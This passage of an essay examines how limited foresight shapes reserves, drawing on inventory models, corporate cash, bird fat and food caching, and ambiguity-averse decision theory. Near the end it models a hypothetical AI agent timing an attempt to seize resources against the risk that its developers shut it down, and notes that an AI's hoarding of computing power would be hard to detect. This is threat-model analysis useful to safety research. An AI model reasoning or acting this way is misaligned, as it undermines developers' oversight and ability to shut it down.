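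But the reserve is finite and proportional to the forecast error. It also depends on how fast the company can respond. If the shop finds a supplier that delivers in four days, it needs only 66 units of safety stock, even if its forecasts don't improve. Four shops with independent errors need 395 units in total if each keeps its own safety stock, but 197 if they share a warehouse.

Unreliable suppliers can matter more than bad forecasts. Saylor Academy gives a version of the formula for delivery times that vary:

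safety stock = *z* × √(*L*σ² + *D*²σ*ₗ*²),

where *L* is now the average delivery time, *D* is average daily demand and σ*ₗ* is the standard deviation of the delivery time. If the shop sells 100 units a day and its deliveries are typically two days early or late, it needs 343 units instead of 99.

Toyota stocked computer chips for similar reasons. Reuters reported in 2021 that Toyota had required its suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long an order took to arrive. It adopted the policy after the 2011 earthquake in Japan interrupted its supplies. Toyota is famous for keeping stocks low, and this reserve covered one hard-to-replace item against a known danger.

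Worse forecasts don't always call for more stock. The edX notes derive the safety factor *z* by minimising total cost, including the cost of running out, which is sometimes low. Suppose a florist earns £1 on each bouquet sold and loses £3 on each one thrown away, so an extra bouquet is worth stocking only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of selling. If the florist expects to sell 100 bouquets, the best stock is about 87 when the typical forecast error is 20, and about 73 when it is 40.

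The rule also assumes that managers know how wrong their forecasts tend to be. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, asked American finance executives for a range that had an 80 per cent chance of containing the stock market's return. The actual return fell within the range only 36 per cent of the time. A manager who was equally overconfident about demand would keep 36 units of safety stock instead of 99, and would run out in more than one in four delivery periods instead of one in twenty. Predicting the stock market is harder than predicting sales, so this example probably overstates the problem.

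### Slack and information as alternatives

Organisations also have reserves that nobody planned. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March defined organisational slack as the difference between the resources an organisation has and the payments it must make to keep its members. Their term "members" covers everyone whose cooperation the organisation needs, including workers, managers and shareholders. A company has slack if, for example, it pays higher wages than it needs to or lets a department grow without asking what it achieves.

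Slack makes an organisation more stable. In good years it absorbs money that would otherwise raise everyone's expectations, and in bad years the organisation can cut it without losing anyone. Cyert and March thought slack does this without anyone intending it. It builds up because people bargain over resources with incomplete information and don't constantly renegotiate. In their account, limited attention leads organisations to hold more than they need, but managers don't deliberately set aside a reserve to make up for poor forecasts.

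Galbraith (1974), in *Organization Design*, started from Simon's work on cognitive limits and argued that the less an organisation knows about a task in advance, the more information its decision-makers have to process while carrying it out. When problems come up faster than managers can deal with them, Galbraith gave the organisation four options, one of which is to choose more slack.

An organisation can create slack by allowing more time, money or stock, so that fewer surprises need a decision. It can also make tasks self-contained, for example by giving each product team its own engineers so that teams don't have to negotiate over them. Both options reduce the amount of information managers have to process. Alternatively, the organisation can increase the amount of information it is able to process by investing in information systems, or by letting people in different departments settle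 problems directly without going through their superiors.

The cheapest option depends partly on the size of the forecast error. Suppose each unit of the shop's safety stock costs £2 a year to keep, and a better forecasting system would cost £150 a year and halve the error. With an error of 20 units a day, the system would save only £99 a year in stock costs, so the shop should keep the extra stock. With an error of 40, it would save £197, so the shop should buy the system. A shop that forecasts worse needs more stock if it doesn't improve its forecasts, but it would also gain more from improving them.

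Galbraith added that an organisation that chooses none of the options will get slack anyway. Its projects will finish late and over budget, and the extra time and money will serve as unplanned slack. Poor foresight therefore increases the resources a project consumes but leaves the organisation with no reserve for the next one.

Emery distinguished two kinds of redundancy, and Franks applies the distinction to ant colonies. An organisation can have redundant parts, such as a substitute for each worker, or redundant functions, meaning workers who can each do several jobs. A workshop with five specialists might need five substitutes to guarantee cover for any absence, or it could teach each specialist a second job. According to Emery, spare parts also need a mechanism to select which are active, and to be reliable that mechanism needs spares too. Versatile workers avoid this problem but need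 more training.

### Why companies hold cash

Firms can spend cash on almost anything, including wages, which they can't pay with spare chips. Corporate cash holdings are therefore a closer test of whether organisations respond to uncertainty by holding general-purpose resources.

*The Determinants and Implications of Corporate Cash Holdings* (Opler, Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson, 1999) studied listed American companies from 1971 to 1994. Companies with riskier cash flows held more cash relative to their other assets. Large companies and those with high credit ratings, which can borrow more easily, held less. Holdings tended to return to a normal level after they rose or fell, much as household savings do in buffer-stock models. When reserves changed sharply, it was mostly because companies had used them to cover operating losses.

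In *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?* (2009), Bates, Kahle and Stulz found that the average American industrial company held 10.5 per cent of its assets in cash in 1980 and 23.2 per cent in 2006. They attributed much of the increase to riskier cash flows and more spending on research. Companies also held smaller inventories by 2006, so some of the extra cash replaced inventory as a reserve.

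These studies show that riskier companies hold more cash, but not that risk is the cause. Alfaro, Bloom and Lin (2024), in *The Finance Uncertainty Multiplier*, addressed this by using changes in uncertainty that individual companies could not have caused, such as more volatile oil prices and exchange rates. When uncertainty rose, the companies most exposed to it held more cash, invested less and hired fewer people. Part of their response was therefore to keep resources as cash instead of spending them on factories and staff.

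Limited access to credit is another reason to hold cash. In *The Cash Flow Sensitivity of Cash* (2004), Almeida, Campello and Weisbach studied American manufacturers from 1971 to 2000. Companies that had trouble raising outside money saved about five or six cents of each additional dollar of cash flow, while other companies did not systematically save any of it. In *The Corporate Propensity to Save* (2009), Riddick and Whited dispute this result. After correcting for errors in measuring companies' investment opportunities, they found that companies tend to save less when cash flow is high, because that is when they have good uses for the money. They also found that uncertain income affects saving more than difficulty raising outside money does.

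None of these studies measures how well managers forecast. A company's cash flows can be volatile because its sales are hard to predict, however good its managers are. The results support the claim that uncertainty increases the demand for reserves, but they don't show that worse forecasters hold more reserves. Ben-David and colleagues provide some evidence against that idea, since companies whose executives were overconfident about their forecasts tended to invest and borrow more.

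### Other explanations for large cash holdings

Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers often keep money they should pay out to shareholders, because running a larger company gives them more power and often more pay. With plenty of cash, they also don't have to persuade investors to fund the company's projects. If Jensen is right, large reserves can be a sign of weak oversight rather than caution.

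The evidence is mixed on whether conflicts between managers and shareholders lead companies to hold more cash. *International Corporate Governance and Corporate Cash Holdings* (Dittmar, Mahrt-Smith and Servaes, 2003) compared more than 11,000 companies in 45 countries and found that those in countries with weak shareholder protection held up to twice as much cash as those in countries with strong protection. But *Corporate Governance and Firm Cash Holdings in the US* (Harford, Mansi and Maxwell, 2008) found that American companies with weaker oversight held less cash, because their managers quickly spent it on acquisitions and other investments. Bates and colleagues found no consistent evidence that such conflicts explained the rise in American companies' cash holdings.

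Taxes explain part of the rise in corporate cash. Until the end of 2017, American companies generally owed additional tax when they brought foreign profits home, so many left the money abroad. *Why Do Firms Hold So Much Cash?* (Foley, Hartzell and colleagues, 2007) found that companies facing a higher tax of this kind held more cash, and held it in the foreign subsidiaries whose profits would be taxed most heavily if brought home. *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* (Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen, 2019) examined domestic and foreign cash separately. It found that precautionary motives could explain the domestic cash but not the foreign cash, which had grown as foreign tax rates fell and shifting income abroad became easier.

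Companies also increasingly depend on intangible assets such as software, patents and staff expertise. A bank can seize and resell a factory if its owner doesn't repay a loan, but it can't do the same with a research team's knowledge. Falato, Kadyrzhanova and colleagues argue in *Rising Intangible Capital, Shrinking Debt Capacity, and the U.S. Corporate Savings Glut* (2022) that companies with more intangible assets can borrow less and so keep more cash in case they need it. This is still precaution, but it could lead a company to hold more cash even if its forecasts hadn't got worse.

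Average cash holdings can also rise when no company becomes more cautious. For example, if 90 companies hold 10 per cent of their assets in cash and ten hold 50 per cent, the average is 14 per cent. If 70 companies hold 10 per cent and 30 hold 50 per cent, it is 22 per cent. Begenau and Palazzo (2021), in *Firm Selection and Corporate Cash Holdings*, found a similar shift in the United States, where the companies joining the stock market increasingly did a lot of research, made little profit at first and started out with large cash reserves. These companies face great uncertainty, so their holdings fit a precautionary motive, but the upward trend is not evidence that existing companies saved more in response to greater uncertainty.

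### When slack stops helping

Slack can support experiments as well as cover losses. Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati measured its benefits and drawbacks in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996). They surveyed 264 departments of two multinational companies and asked managers how much their output would suffer over the next year if 10 per cent of their staff's time went to unrelated work. They asked a similar question about a 10 per cent budget cut. They treated departments whose output would suffer little as having a lot of slack.

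Departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated most. Nohria and Gulati explain this by two opposing effects. More spare time and money let people try ideas that might fail, but also make managers slower to stop projects that are going badly.

The survey does not show that slack caused the difference, because departments with routine work may need less innovation and also find it easier to spare people. It also measures innovation, whereas Simon's animal needed only to survive. A department could have more slack than is best for innovation and still too little to survive a bad year.

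## Fat reserves, food stores and risky foraging in animals

Like Simon's imaginary animal, a small bird in winter starves if it goes too long without a meal. It carries its main reserve as fat, but too much fat is also dangerous. A heavier bird is slower to escape from a hawk. It also needs more food each day, so it may have to forage longer in the open.

Lima (1986) and McNamara and Houston (1990) were among the first to model this trade-off. *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans* (Nettle, Andrews and Bateson, 2016) reviews these models and later ones. Their assumptions differ, but in all of them the best amount of fat depends on the risk of a food shortage. If that risk is zero, an animal should carry very little fat.

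### Adding the risks of starvation and predation

McNamara, Higginson and Verhulst (2015), in *The influence of the starvation–predation trade‐off on the relationship between ambient temperature*, write an animal's daily risk of death in winter as

*iS*(*d*) + *tak*.

Here *i* is the average number of times a day that something such as bad weather stops the animal from feeding. *S*(*d*) is the chance that an interruption lasts longer than *d* days, the time the animal can live on its fat. The predation risk is the product of the share of the day the animal spends foraging (*t*), the rate at which predators attack it while it forages (*a*) and the chance that an attack kills it (*k*). More fat lowers *S*(*d*) but raises *t* and *k*.

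In their standard case, interruptions come once every ten days and *S*(*d*) = 1/(1 + 25*d*³), so one interruption in 26 lasts more than a day. The table uses these figures for starvation. For predation it uses a simplified, invented risk of 0.75 deaths a day per 1,000 birds for each day's worth of fat they carry.

| Fat reserve, in days | Daily deaths from starvation per 1,000 birds | Daily deaths from predation per 1,000 birds | Total | Chance of surviving 100 days |
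|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 0.75 | 4.60 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 2.30 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.25 | 2.40 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 74% |

The best reserve is about two days' worth. A third day's worth would prevent 0.35 deaths from starvation but cause 0.75 from predation. In the full model, the best-adapted bird is 20 to 30 per cent fat, which is also roughly two to three days' worth for a 45-gram bird that burns about 5 grams of fat a day.

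In this example, the best reserve rises only from 2.0 to 2.4 days if interruptions become twice as frequent, and falls to 1.7 days if each day's worth of fat becomes twice as dangerous to carry.

Nettle and colleagues use a model in which an animal decides how much to eat whenever it finds food. It burns one unit of energy per period and is likely to starve if its reserves fall below two units, but each unit it carries slightly raises its risk of dying from other causes. An animal that always finds food should eat only when its reserves are down to two units. That threshold rises to four units if it finds food 80 per cent of the time, and to seven if it finds food 40 per cent of the time. Its reserves settle around a fixed level, like a household's buffer-stock target.

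The animal in this model knows exactly how likely it is to find food. The model therefore shows that animals should carry more fat when their food supply is uncertain, but it does not show that animals that predict the supply less accurately should carry more than better predictors in the same environment.

### What birds do when their food becomes unpredictable

Ekman and Hake (1990) gave captive greenfinches either unlimited food or the same total amount at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the 11 birds gained weight on the unpredictable schedule, and the leanest responded most. Similarly, the low-ranking birds in willow tit flocks, which others can drive away from food, carry the most fat. They lost weight when experimenters removed the dominant birds.

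*Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) reviews four experiments in which starlings gained about 3 per cent in weight within a week of losing reliable access to food. They gained weight while eating less, so they must have been using less energy. In a 19-week experiment, starlings that unpredictably went without food for five hours on most days ended up about 2.7 per cent heavier than others. Their feathers also regrew more slowly and their blood cells showed signs of faster ageing, which suggests that they built up fat at the expense of maintaining their bodies.

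Not all experiments find this effect. Zebra finches did not gain weight when their food became unpredictable. Starlings gained weight when they unpredictably lost 29 per cent of their feeding time, but in another experiment they lost weight when they missed 40 per cent of it. A bird may be unable to find enough food to build a larger reserve, even if it would benefit from one.

Most of these experiments made the birds' food both irregular and hard to predict. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, separated the two. Over 32 days, 16 starlings went without food for five hours on half of the days, at varying times. For eight of the birds, the inside of the food bowl was green for an hour before each shortage. The other eight saw green just as often, but at times unrelated to the shortages. Both groups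 faced the same shortages, but only the first could foresee them. This is close to an ideal test of whether poor foresight increases the demand for reserves.

The birds without a warning ate more and were heavier overall, after the researchers allowed for how recently each bird had gone without food. The researchers had expected the warned birds to eat more when the bowl turned green, but these birds ate less. They still lost less weight during the shortage, probably because they had learned to reduce their energy use in time. Foresight therefore seems to have reduced their need for a reserve.

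This is modest evidence, since each group had only eight birds. Both groups gained weight, by about 1.9 per cent on average. The researchers had predicted that the unwarned birds would gain weight faster, but they did not. The overall difference in weight came from an exploratory analysis.

### The insurance hypothesis about human weight

Nettle and colleagues propose that people have inherited a similar response. According to their "insurance hypothesis", signs that food may run short lead people to eat more than they use and store the rest as fat. This would help explain why obesity in rich countries is more common among poor people, especially women. The hypothesis requires only that storing fat in response to such signs helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, not that obesity is good for anyone today.

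A meta-analysis tested the hypothesis by combining 125 studies that compared people's weight with how secure they considered their access to food. The odds of being overweight or obese were 21 per cent higher for people with insecure access. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished because they found no effect reduced the figure to about 13 per cent.

The association came mainly from women in high-income countries, whose odds were about 50 per cent higher. It was absent in men, weak in children, and close to zero on average in low- and middle-income countries. However, a later study in an upper-middle-income country, *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity* (2026), found more obesity among people with severe food insecurity, with no significant difference between the sexes.

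Nettle and colleagues suggest that people in poorer countries may want a larger reserve but be unable to build one, because the food they can get contains too little energy. In Trinidad and Tobago, for example, people with insecure access to food were no heavier than others but were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight.

The explanation for men is less successful. If extra weight was more harmful to ancestral men than to ancestral women, perhaps because men travelled further and fought more, then men should respond less to food insecurity. But the same assumption implies that men should be very lean everywhere, whereas men's weight has risen as steeply as women's around the world. Nettle and colleagues accept that the hypothesis can only partly explain obesity.

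*Epidemiological foundations for the Insurance Hypothesis*, a commentary by Boden and McLeod published with the article, focuses on the methods of the human studies. Most of these studies compare people at a single time, so poverty could cause both food insecurity and weight gain. Adjusting for social and economic position weakened the association between the two only slightly, but it can't rule out every shared cause. Another commentary called for human-specific models that account for how people use information.

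Another difficulty is that people with little money may eat fattening food simply because it is cheap. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson discuss how such constraints relate to their hypothesis in their reply to the commentaries. The hypothesis is about why a response evolved, not how it works in the body. The two explanations are compatible, since a taste for energy-rich food could be how people build up a reserve.

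Bateson and Pepper point out that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly by making people's access to food insecure and measuring their weight. In the closest experiments, volunteers ate either six meals a day or an irregular number between three and nine, with the same total energy over two weeks. On the irregular schedule, their bodies used less energy to process meals, but they did not gain significantly more weight. The volunteers knew the schedule in advance, so the experiments tested the effect of irregular meals, not uncertainty.

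### Food stored outside the body

Jays, nutcrackers and some other birds hide food and come back for it later, which lets them keep a large reserve without carrying it. According to *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, they can hide thousands of items for hours to months, and they recover between 50 and 99 per cent of them.

To eat 1,000 hidden nuts, a bird must hide about 1,010 if it recovers 99 per cent of what it hides, and 2,000 if it recovers half. A bird with a bad memory needs to hide more nuts to get the same number of meals, but hiding each nut is also less worthwhile. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, a review of tits and chickadees, describes hoarding and not hoarding as two entirely different wintering strategies associated with different cognitive abilities. Storing fat requires no memory, but hoarding works best for a bird that can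 remember where the food is.

Hidden food can also rot or be stolen. Experiments described in *Why might animals remember?* show that scrub-jays take both into account. The birds prefer wax worms to peanuts if they buried the worms recently, but peanuts if the worms have had time to decay. They can also remember which other birds were watching when they hid their food.

Researchers disagree about whether these birds plan for the future. *Episodic memory in animals?* describes an experiment by Raby and colleagues in which scrub-jays spent the night in one of two compartments and could learn that only one provided peanuts for breakfast. When the birds could hide food in both compartments in the evening, they tended to put each kind of food in the compartment that would otherwise lack it. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* reports that other experiments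 have found similar behaviour, which is consistent with the birds using memories of past events to anticipate what they will need.

But a bird could also do this by following a simple rule, such as hiding food wherever it has previously found too little. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* summarises a criticism by Suddendorf and Corballis, who argue that scrub-jays in a related experiment did not prefer to store the food they would later want more.

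Other results also suggest that the urge to hide food doesn't depend on a plan to eat it. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* found that the birds were as willing to hide food they could recover after 49 hours as food they could recover after one. The jays will hide food even when recovering it brings no reward. They might value early and late recovery equally, or they might not represent the delay at all. A bird could also have an inherited urge to store food and still use its memory to decide where to put it.

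### When an animal should gamble

An animal's best chance of surviving is sometimes to take a risk. Suppose a bird has 5 units of energy, needs 10 to survive the night, and has time for one more meal. One patch of ground always provides 4 units, while another provides 0 or 8 with equal probability. The safe patch would leave the bird with 9 units, too few to survive, so it should choose the risky patch, which gives it an even chance of surviving. A bird with 7 units should choose the safe patch, because that guarantees its survival.

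*A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) gives the energy-budget rule as Stephens derived it in 1981. When two ways of foraging have the same average return, an animal should choose the more variable one if that average would leave it short of energy at nightfall, and the less variable one otherwise. The rule can lead an animal with small reserves to take more risks than one with larger reserves.

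Caraco and colleagues tested the idea in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. As *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes, one feeder always gave them the same number of seeds, while another gave a varying number with the same average. The juncos preferred the steady feeder when they were getting plenty of energy and the variable one when they were getting too little.

Later experiments have mostly failed to repeat this result. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden, in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch between caution and gambling when experimenters changed the animals' energy budget. This may be because the rule assumes animals know the odds, whereas in experiments they have to learn them. The animals may also not have been close enough to starving. According to *On the origin of risk sensitivity* (2015), the rule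 holds only when an animal expects to end the day near the threshold for survival, because otherwise natural selection has little effect on the choice.

*Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* found half of the predicted pattern. Rats avoided variable patches when food was quick to reach. When food took longer to reach, they treated variable and steady patches alike rather than preferring the variable ones.

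The order of animals' choices is harder to reconcile with the rule. An animal that gambles because it is short of food should gamble again if it loses, since it is then even shorter of food. But monkeys often leave a variable option after a bad result, and rats tend to stay with one after a good result. Houston and Rosenström show that the rule never predicts switching away after a loss. These animals seem to respond to their latest result instead of calculating whether they will survive the night.

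Houston and Rosenström also reject the idea that species from unpredictable environments should generally prefer risk. Such environments may instead favour ways of coping with variation, such as using less energy or hoarding food.

### How selection can replace forecasting

Natural selection can make an animal prepare for shortages even if the animal can't foresee them and doesn't know that it can't. If individuals with too little fat die in hard winters, later generations can inherit a tendency to store enough without any individual estimating how likely a hard winter is.

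Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018), in *Trust your gut*, used simulations to measure how much an animal loses by not forecasting. Food was plentiful in some periods and scarce in others, and each animal had to decide how hard to look for it. Some animals used all their past successes and failures to estimate the probability that times were good, while others responded only to how much fat they had. In their standard case, the two strategies differed by 0.04 per cent in survival over a simulated winter. An animal's fat works as a simple memory because it tends to rise in good times and fall in bad ones. Estimating the probability had a clear advantage only when food supplies changed both often and drastically.

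They also considered an animal that doesn't track conditions and acts on a fixed estimate of the probability that food is plentiful. It survived best if this estimate was lower than the true probability, because eating too much in good times does less harm than eating too little in bad times. Under these assumptions, selection would favour a pessimistic rule in an animal that can't tell good times from bad.

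Animals can also inherit precautions that are triggered by the wrong cues. In one experiment, starlings gained as much weight when their food disappeared at the same time every day as when it disappeared at random times. The birds may not have learned the schedule. But Bateson and Pepper suggest that if interruptions in food were usually unpredictable in the past, animals may have evolved to store fat whenever food is interrupted, even if they could predict exactly when it will return.

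## Hedging when the probabilities are unknown

Most agents in these models know the probabilities they face, or at least act on a single estimate of them. A poor forecaster may face ambiguity, with several plausible estimates and no good way to choose among them. An agent can often protect itself against ambiguity by changing what it holds, without holding more.

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives the standard example. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on, but preferred to bet on the urn with the known proportions.

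No single probability can explain these choices. Someone who would rather bet on red from the known urn must think red has less than a 50% chance in the other urn. But they would also rather bet on black from the known urn, so they must think the same about black.

Ellsberg asked these questions informally. A few people preferred the unknown urn, and some had no preference. But many of those who avoided it, including Leonard Savage, who had formulated the usual axioms of rational choice, stood by their choices after realising that these choices broke the axioms.

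Ellsberg describes ambiguity as low confidence in one's own estimates. More information doesn't always reduce it, because the information may be unreliable or contradictory. The results of a research project and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent are likely to be ambiguous.

People may also avoid such bets for reasons other than missing probabilities. In two experiments reported in *Ellsberg Meets Keynes at an Urn*, Chew, Miao and Zhong (2023) found that people's attitudes to ambiguity were linked to their attitudes to bets with almost objective odds, and concluded that attitudes to different kinds of uncertainty have a common component.

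### Planning for the worst plausible probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, model an agent that considers a whole set *C* of probability distributions. It gives an option *f* the value

*J*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)],

which is the expected utility of *f* under whichever distribution in the set is worst for it. The agent then picks the option with the highest value. For example, suppose someone thinks that the unknown urn contains between 30 and 70 red balls. If their utility is proportional to money, they value a bet on either colour from that urn at $30, and a bet on the known urn at $50.

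Under one of the axioms behind this formula, an agent that is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain that this axiom captures hedging.

Suppose asset A pays 10 in one state of the world and nothing in the other, while asset B does the reverse. The probability of the first state could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. One unit of A is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3 to a maxmin agent, and so is one unit of B. Half a unit of each pays 5 whatever happens, so it is worth 5. Two units of A are worth only 6, although they cost twice as much.

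More generally, *a* units of A and *b* units of B are worth

5(*a* + *b*) − 2|*a* − *b*|.

The agent loses value only to the extent that its holdings are unbalanced. If it already has two units of A, a third unit adds 3, while a first unit of B adds 7. A wider range of probabilities would increase the penalty for imbalance but would not change the value of a balanced holding.

The agent may not need to own both assets. Ellsberg notes that people who are free to choose a colour could toss a coin to decide, which gives them an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Similarly, tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth 5 to the maxmin agent before the toss. But the agent must be willing to accept the result, because once the coin has landed it will have only A or only B, each worth 3.

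Ambiguity can make general-purpose resources more attractive relative to specialised ones. An asset that yields 5 in both states is worth 5 to this agent, compared with 3 for A. An agent that cared only about averages and was sure each state had a 50% chance would value all three assets equally.

Hedging can also require more resources in total. If an agent must have 10 whatever happens, it needs a unit of A and a unit of B, whereas an agent that could foresee the state would need only one of them.

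### Guarding against models close to one's own

Gilboa and Schmeidler don't specify where the set of probabilities comes from. In robust control, the agent starts with one model of the world and guards against others that are close to it. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe an agent that imagines an opponent who changes the model to hurt it. In simplified notation, the agent chooses a plan *c* to achieve

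max over *c* of min over *q* of {E*_q*[*u*(*c*)] + θ*D*(*q*, *q*₀)}.

Here *q*₀ is the agent's own model and *q* is the one the opponent chooses. *D* is relative entropy, a measure of how easily data could reveal the difference between the two. θ is the opponent's penalty for each unit of that difference. If θ is very large, the opponent keeps *q* close to *q*₀, and the agent acts as if it trusted its model. With a smaller θ, the agent guards against models further from its own.

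In another version, the opponent faces no penalty but must choose a model within a certain distance of the agent's own. This is maxmin expected utility with those models as the set of probabilities. Hansen and colleagues show that the two versions lead to the same decisions if their settings match.

The table applies the penalty formula to assets A and B, for an agent whose own model gives each state a 50% chance.

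| θ | Value of one A | Value of two A | Value of one A and one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 10 |

At θ = 5, a second unit of A adds about 0.5, while a unit of B adds 7.2. An agent that depends more on the first state can lose more if its model is wrong about that state.

How much an agent should distrust its model depends on how much data it has. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* compares a consumer's own income model with the worst one it guards against. A statistical test would pick the wrong model 41 per cent of the time with five years of quarterly data, but only 2 per cent of the time with 40 years. An agent that has little experience, or remembers little of it, therefore has good reason to guard against more models.

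### When distrust raises saving

An agent that distrusts its income forecast may save more even if it is not prudent. In the earlier two-year example, an agent with quadratic utility saved nothing extra when it earned 100 in the first year and was equally likely to earn 50 or 150 in the second. Suppose instead that it is a maxmin agent and thinks the chance of earning 150 could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. It plans for 30 per cent, so it expects to earn 80 in the second year and saves 10. A maxmin agent with logarithmic utility saves 17.6, compared with 11.2 when the two incomes are known to be equally likely.

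In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (1999), Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini found a similar effect in a long-run model with quadratic utility. Their consumer guards against the possibility that bad times will last longer than it expects, so it saves as if it were more patient. With the income shocks in QuantEcon's example, a consumer with a discount factor β of 0.95 and a moderate distrust of its income model saves like a consumer who trusts the model and has a β of about 0.97.

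This result supports the claim that limited agents seek more resources. A sufficiently patient agent can lack a finite savings target, so distrust might push an agent that is almost that patient into accumulating without limit. But the equivalence between distrust and patience holds for quadratic utility, where an agent eventually has all it can use. In the example, if the consumer's original model is right, the gap between its consumption and the most it can use shrinks by an average of about 2 per cent per period. Once the gap has closed, the consumer has no reason to keep accumulating.

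The equivalence also makes distrust hard to detect. According to QuantEcon, a researcher cannot use data on consumption and investment to tell a distrustful consumer from a trusting one with a different discount factor, but can use asset prices to do so. Someone who saw an AI system building up a reserve of computing power would face the same difficulty.

Economists call the tendency to save more because of ambiguity "ambiguity prudence". Disliking ambiguity is not enough to produce it. Suppose the agent in the two-year example knows that its average income next year will be 100, but not whether the possible incomes are 75 and 125 or 50 and 150. The wider range is worse for any risk-averse agent, so a maxmin agent plans for that range. It saves 11 if its utility is logarithmic, but still saves nothing if its utility is quadratic.

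Ambiguity about what savings will be worth can even reduce saving. Suppose an agent has 200 to spend over two years and saves 100 when it expects its savings to keep their value. If it is a maxmin agent and thinks its savings might lose up to half their value, it plans for that loss. With a relative risk aversion ρ of 2, it then saves 117 to make up for some of the loss. With ρ = 1 it still saves 100, and with ρ = ½ it saves only 67 because the lower return makes saving less worthwhile. An AI system that can't predict whether its stored resources will still be useful next year might therefore store fewer of them.

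### When ambiguity delays or hastens an irreversible step

When the probabilities are known, greater volatility usually gives an investor a reason to wait because it makes the opportunity to invest more valuable. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, found that ambiguity about the probabilities can also make waiting more attractive. Ambiguity makes the opportunity less valuable, but it reduces the value of investing immediately even more.

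Their simplest example resembles the earlier widget factory. Suppose the factory costs 1,250 instead of 1,600. If the firm is sure that the price has a 50 per cent chance of rising, building now is worth 950 and waiting a year is worth 932, so it builds. If the chance could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, a maxmin firm values building now at 550 and waiting at 559, so it waits. Waiting protects the firm from the low price, because it can stay out if the price falls.

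In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, Miao and Wang (2004) give an example in which ambiguity has the opposite effect. A project is worth 100 today and costs 145. Its value rises or falls by 50% in each of the next two periods, so two rises take it to 225. The discount factor β is 0.2, and the investor receives the project's full value when they invest.

After one rise, the project is worth 150, and investing brings a profit of 5. If the investor is sure that another rise has a 50 per cent chance, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, so it waits. If the chance could be either 50 or 25 per cent, a maxmin investor values waiting at 4, so it invests.

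Miao and Wang explain the difference by where the ambiguity lies. If investing settles what the investor will get, only waiting is ambiguous, so ambiguity hastens the investment. If the payoff remains ambiguous after the investment is made, ambiguity can lead the investor to delay. By the same reasoning, the owners of a failing firm may put off closing it if they do not know what they could earn elsewhere.

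An AI agent deciding whether to seize resources could face both kinds of ambiguity. Suppose the resources are worth 100 to it and an attempt costs 25. With a volatility of 20 per cent and no risk of losing the opportunity, the agent should act, under the earlier formula, when the expected value of an attempt reaches 50. If it is sure an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, it should act now. If the chance could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, a maxmin agent values the attempt at 30, so it waits.

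But the agent may also be unsure how long it has before its developers shut it down. If the yearly risk of shutdown could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent, it plans for 20 per cent, and the value at which it acts falls from 50 to 33. The agent therefore waits longer if it is bad at predicting whether an attempt would succeed, but acts sooner if it is bad at predicting its developers' plans.

Some evidence suggests that people act early when doing so gets them out of an ambiguous position. Izhakian and Yermack, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, studied when executives used their options to buy company shares. Executives held their options longer when the share price was more volatile, but tended to exercise them early when there was more ambiguity. This fits Miao and Wang's explanation if the executives then sold the shares, because they would have exchanged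 an uncertain future payoff for cash.

### Whether limited agents would reason this way

These agents forecast badly but reason perfectly. They know roughly how wrong they could be, and they find the worst plausible model for each plan. An overconfident agent would not look for other models. Even an agent that knew its limits might be unable to do the calculations, since comparing 100 plans takes 100 calculations under one model but 5,000 under 50 models checked one by one.

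The additional work is sometimes much smaller. Hansen and colleagues show that the penalty version of robust control has the same solution as an ordinary problem in which the agent trusts its model but is more averse to risk. The version with a fixed set of models requires the agent to track an additional variable. Both versions still require the agent to plan far ahead. If an agent distrusts its model too much, the problem may have no solution, as QuantEcon shows for the consumer with quadratic utility.

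As a shortcut, a limited agent could always use the same pessimistic estimate, as some of the simulated foraging animals did. This can lead it to save more, but it doesn't make it hedge. In the saving example, an agent with quadratic utility that simply expects to earn 80 next year also saves 10. In the hedging example, an agent that always assumes the first state has a 30 per cent chance values A at 3 and B at 7, so it buys only B. If the chance is really 70 per cent, each unit of B pays only 3 on average. The maxmin agent avoids this mistake because the probability it treats as the worst case depends on what it holds.

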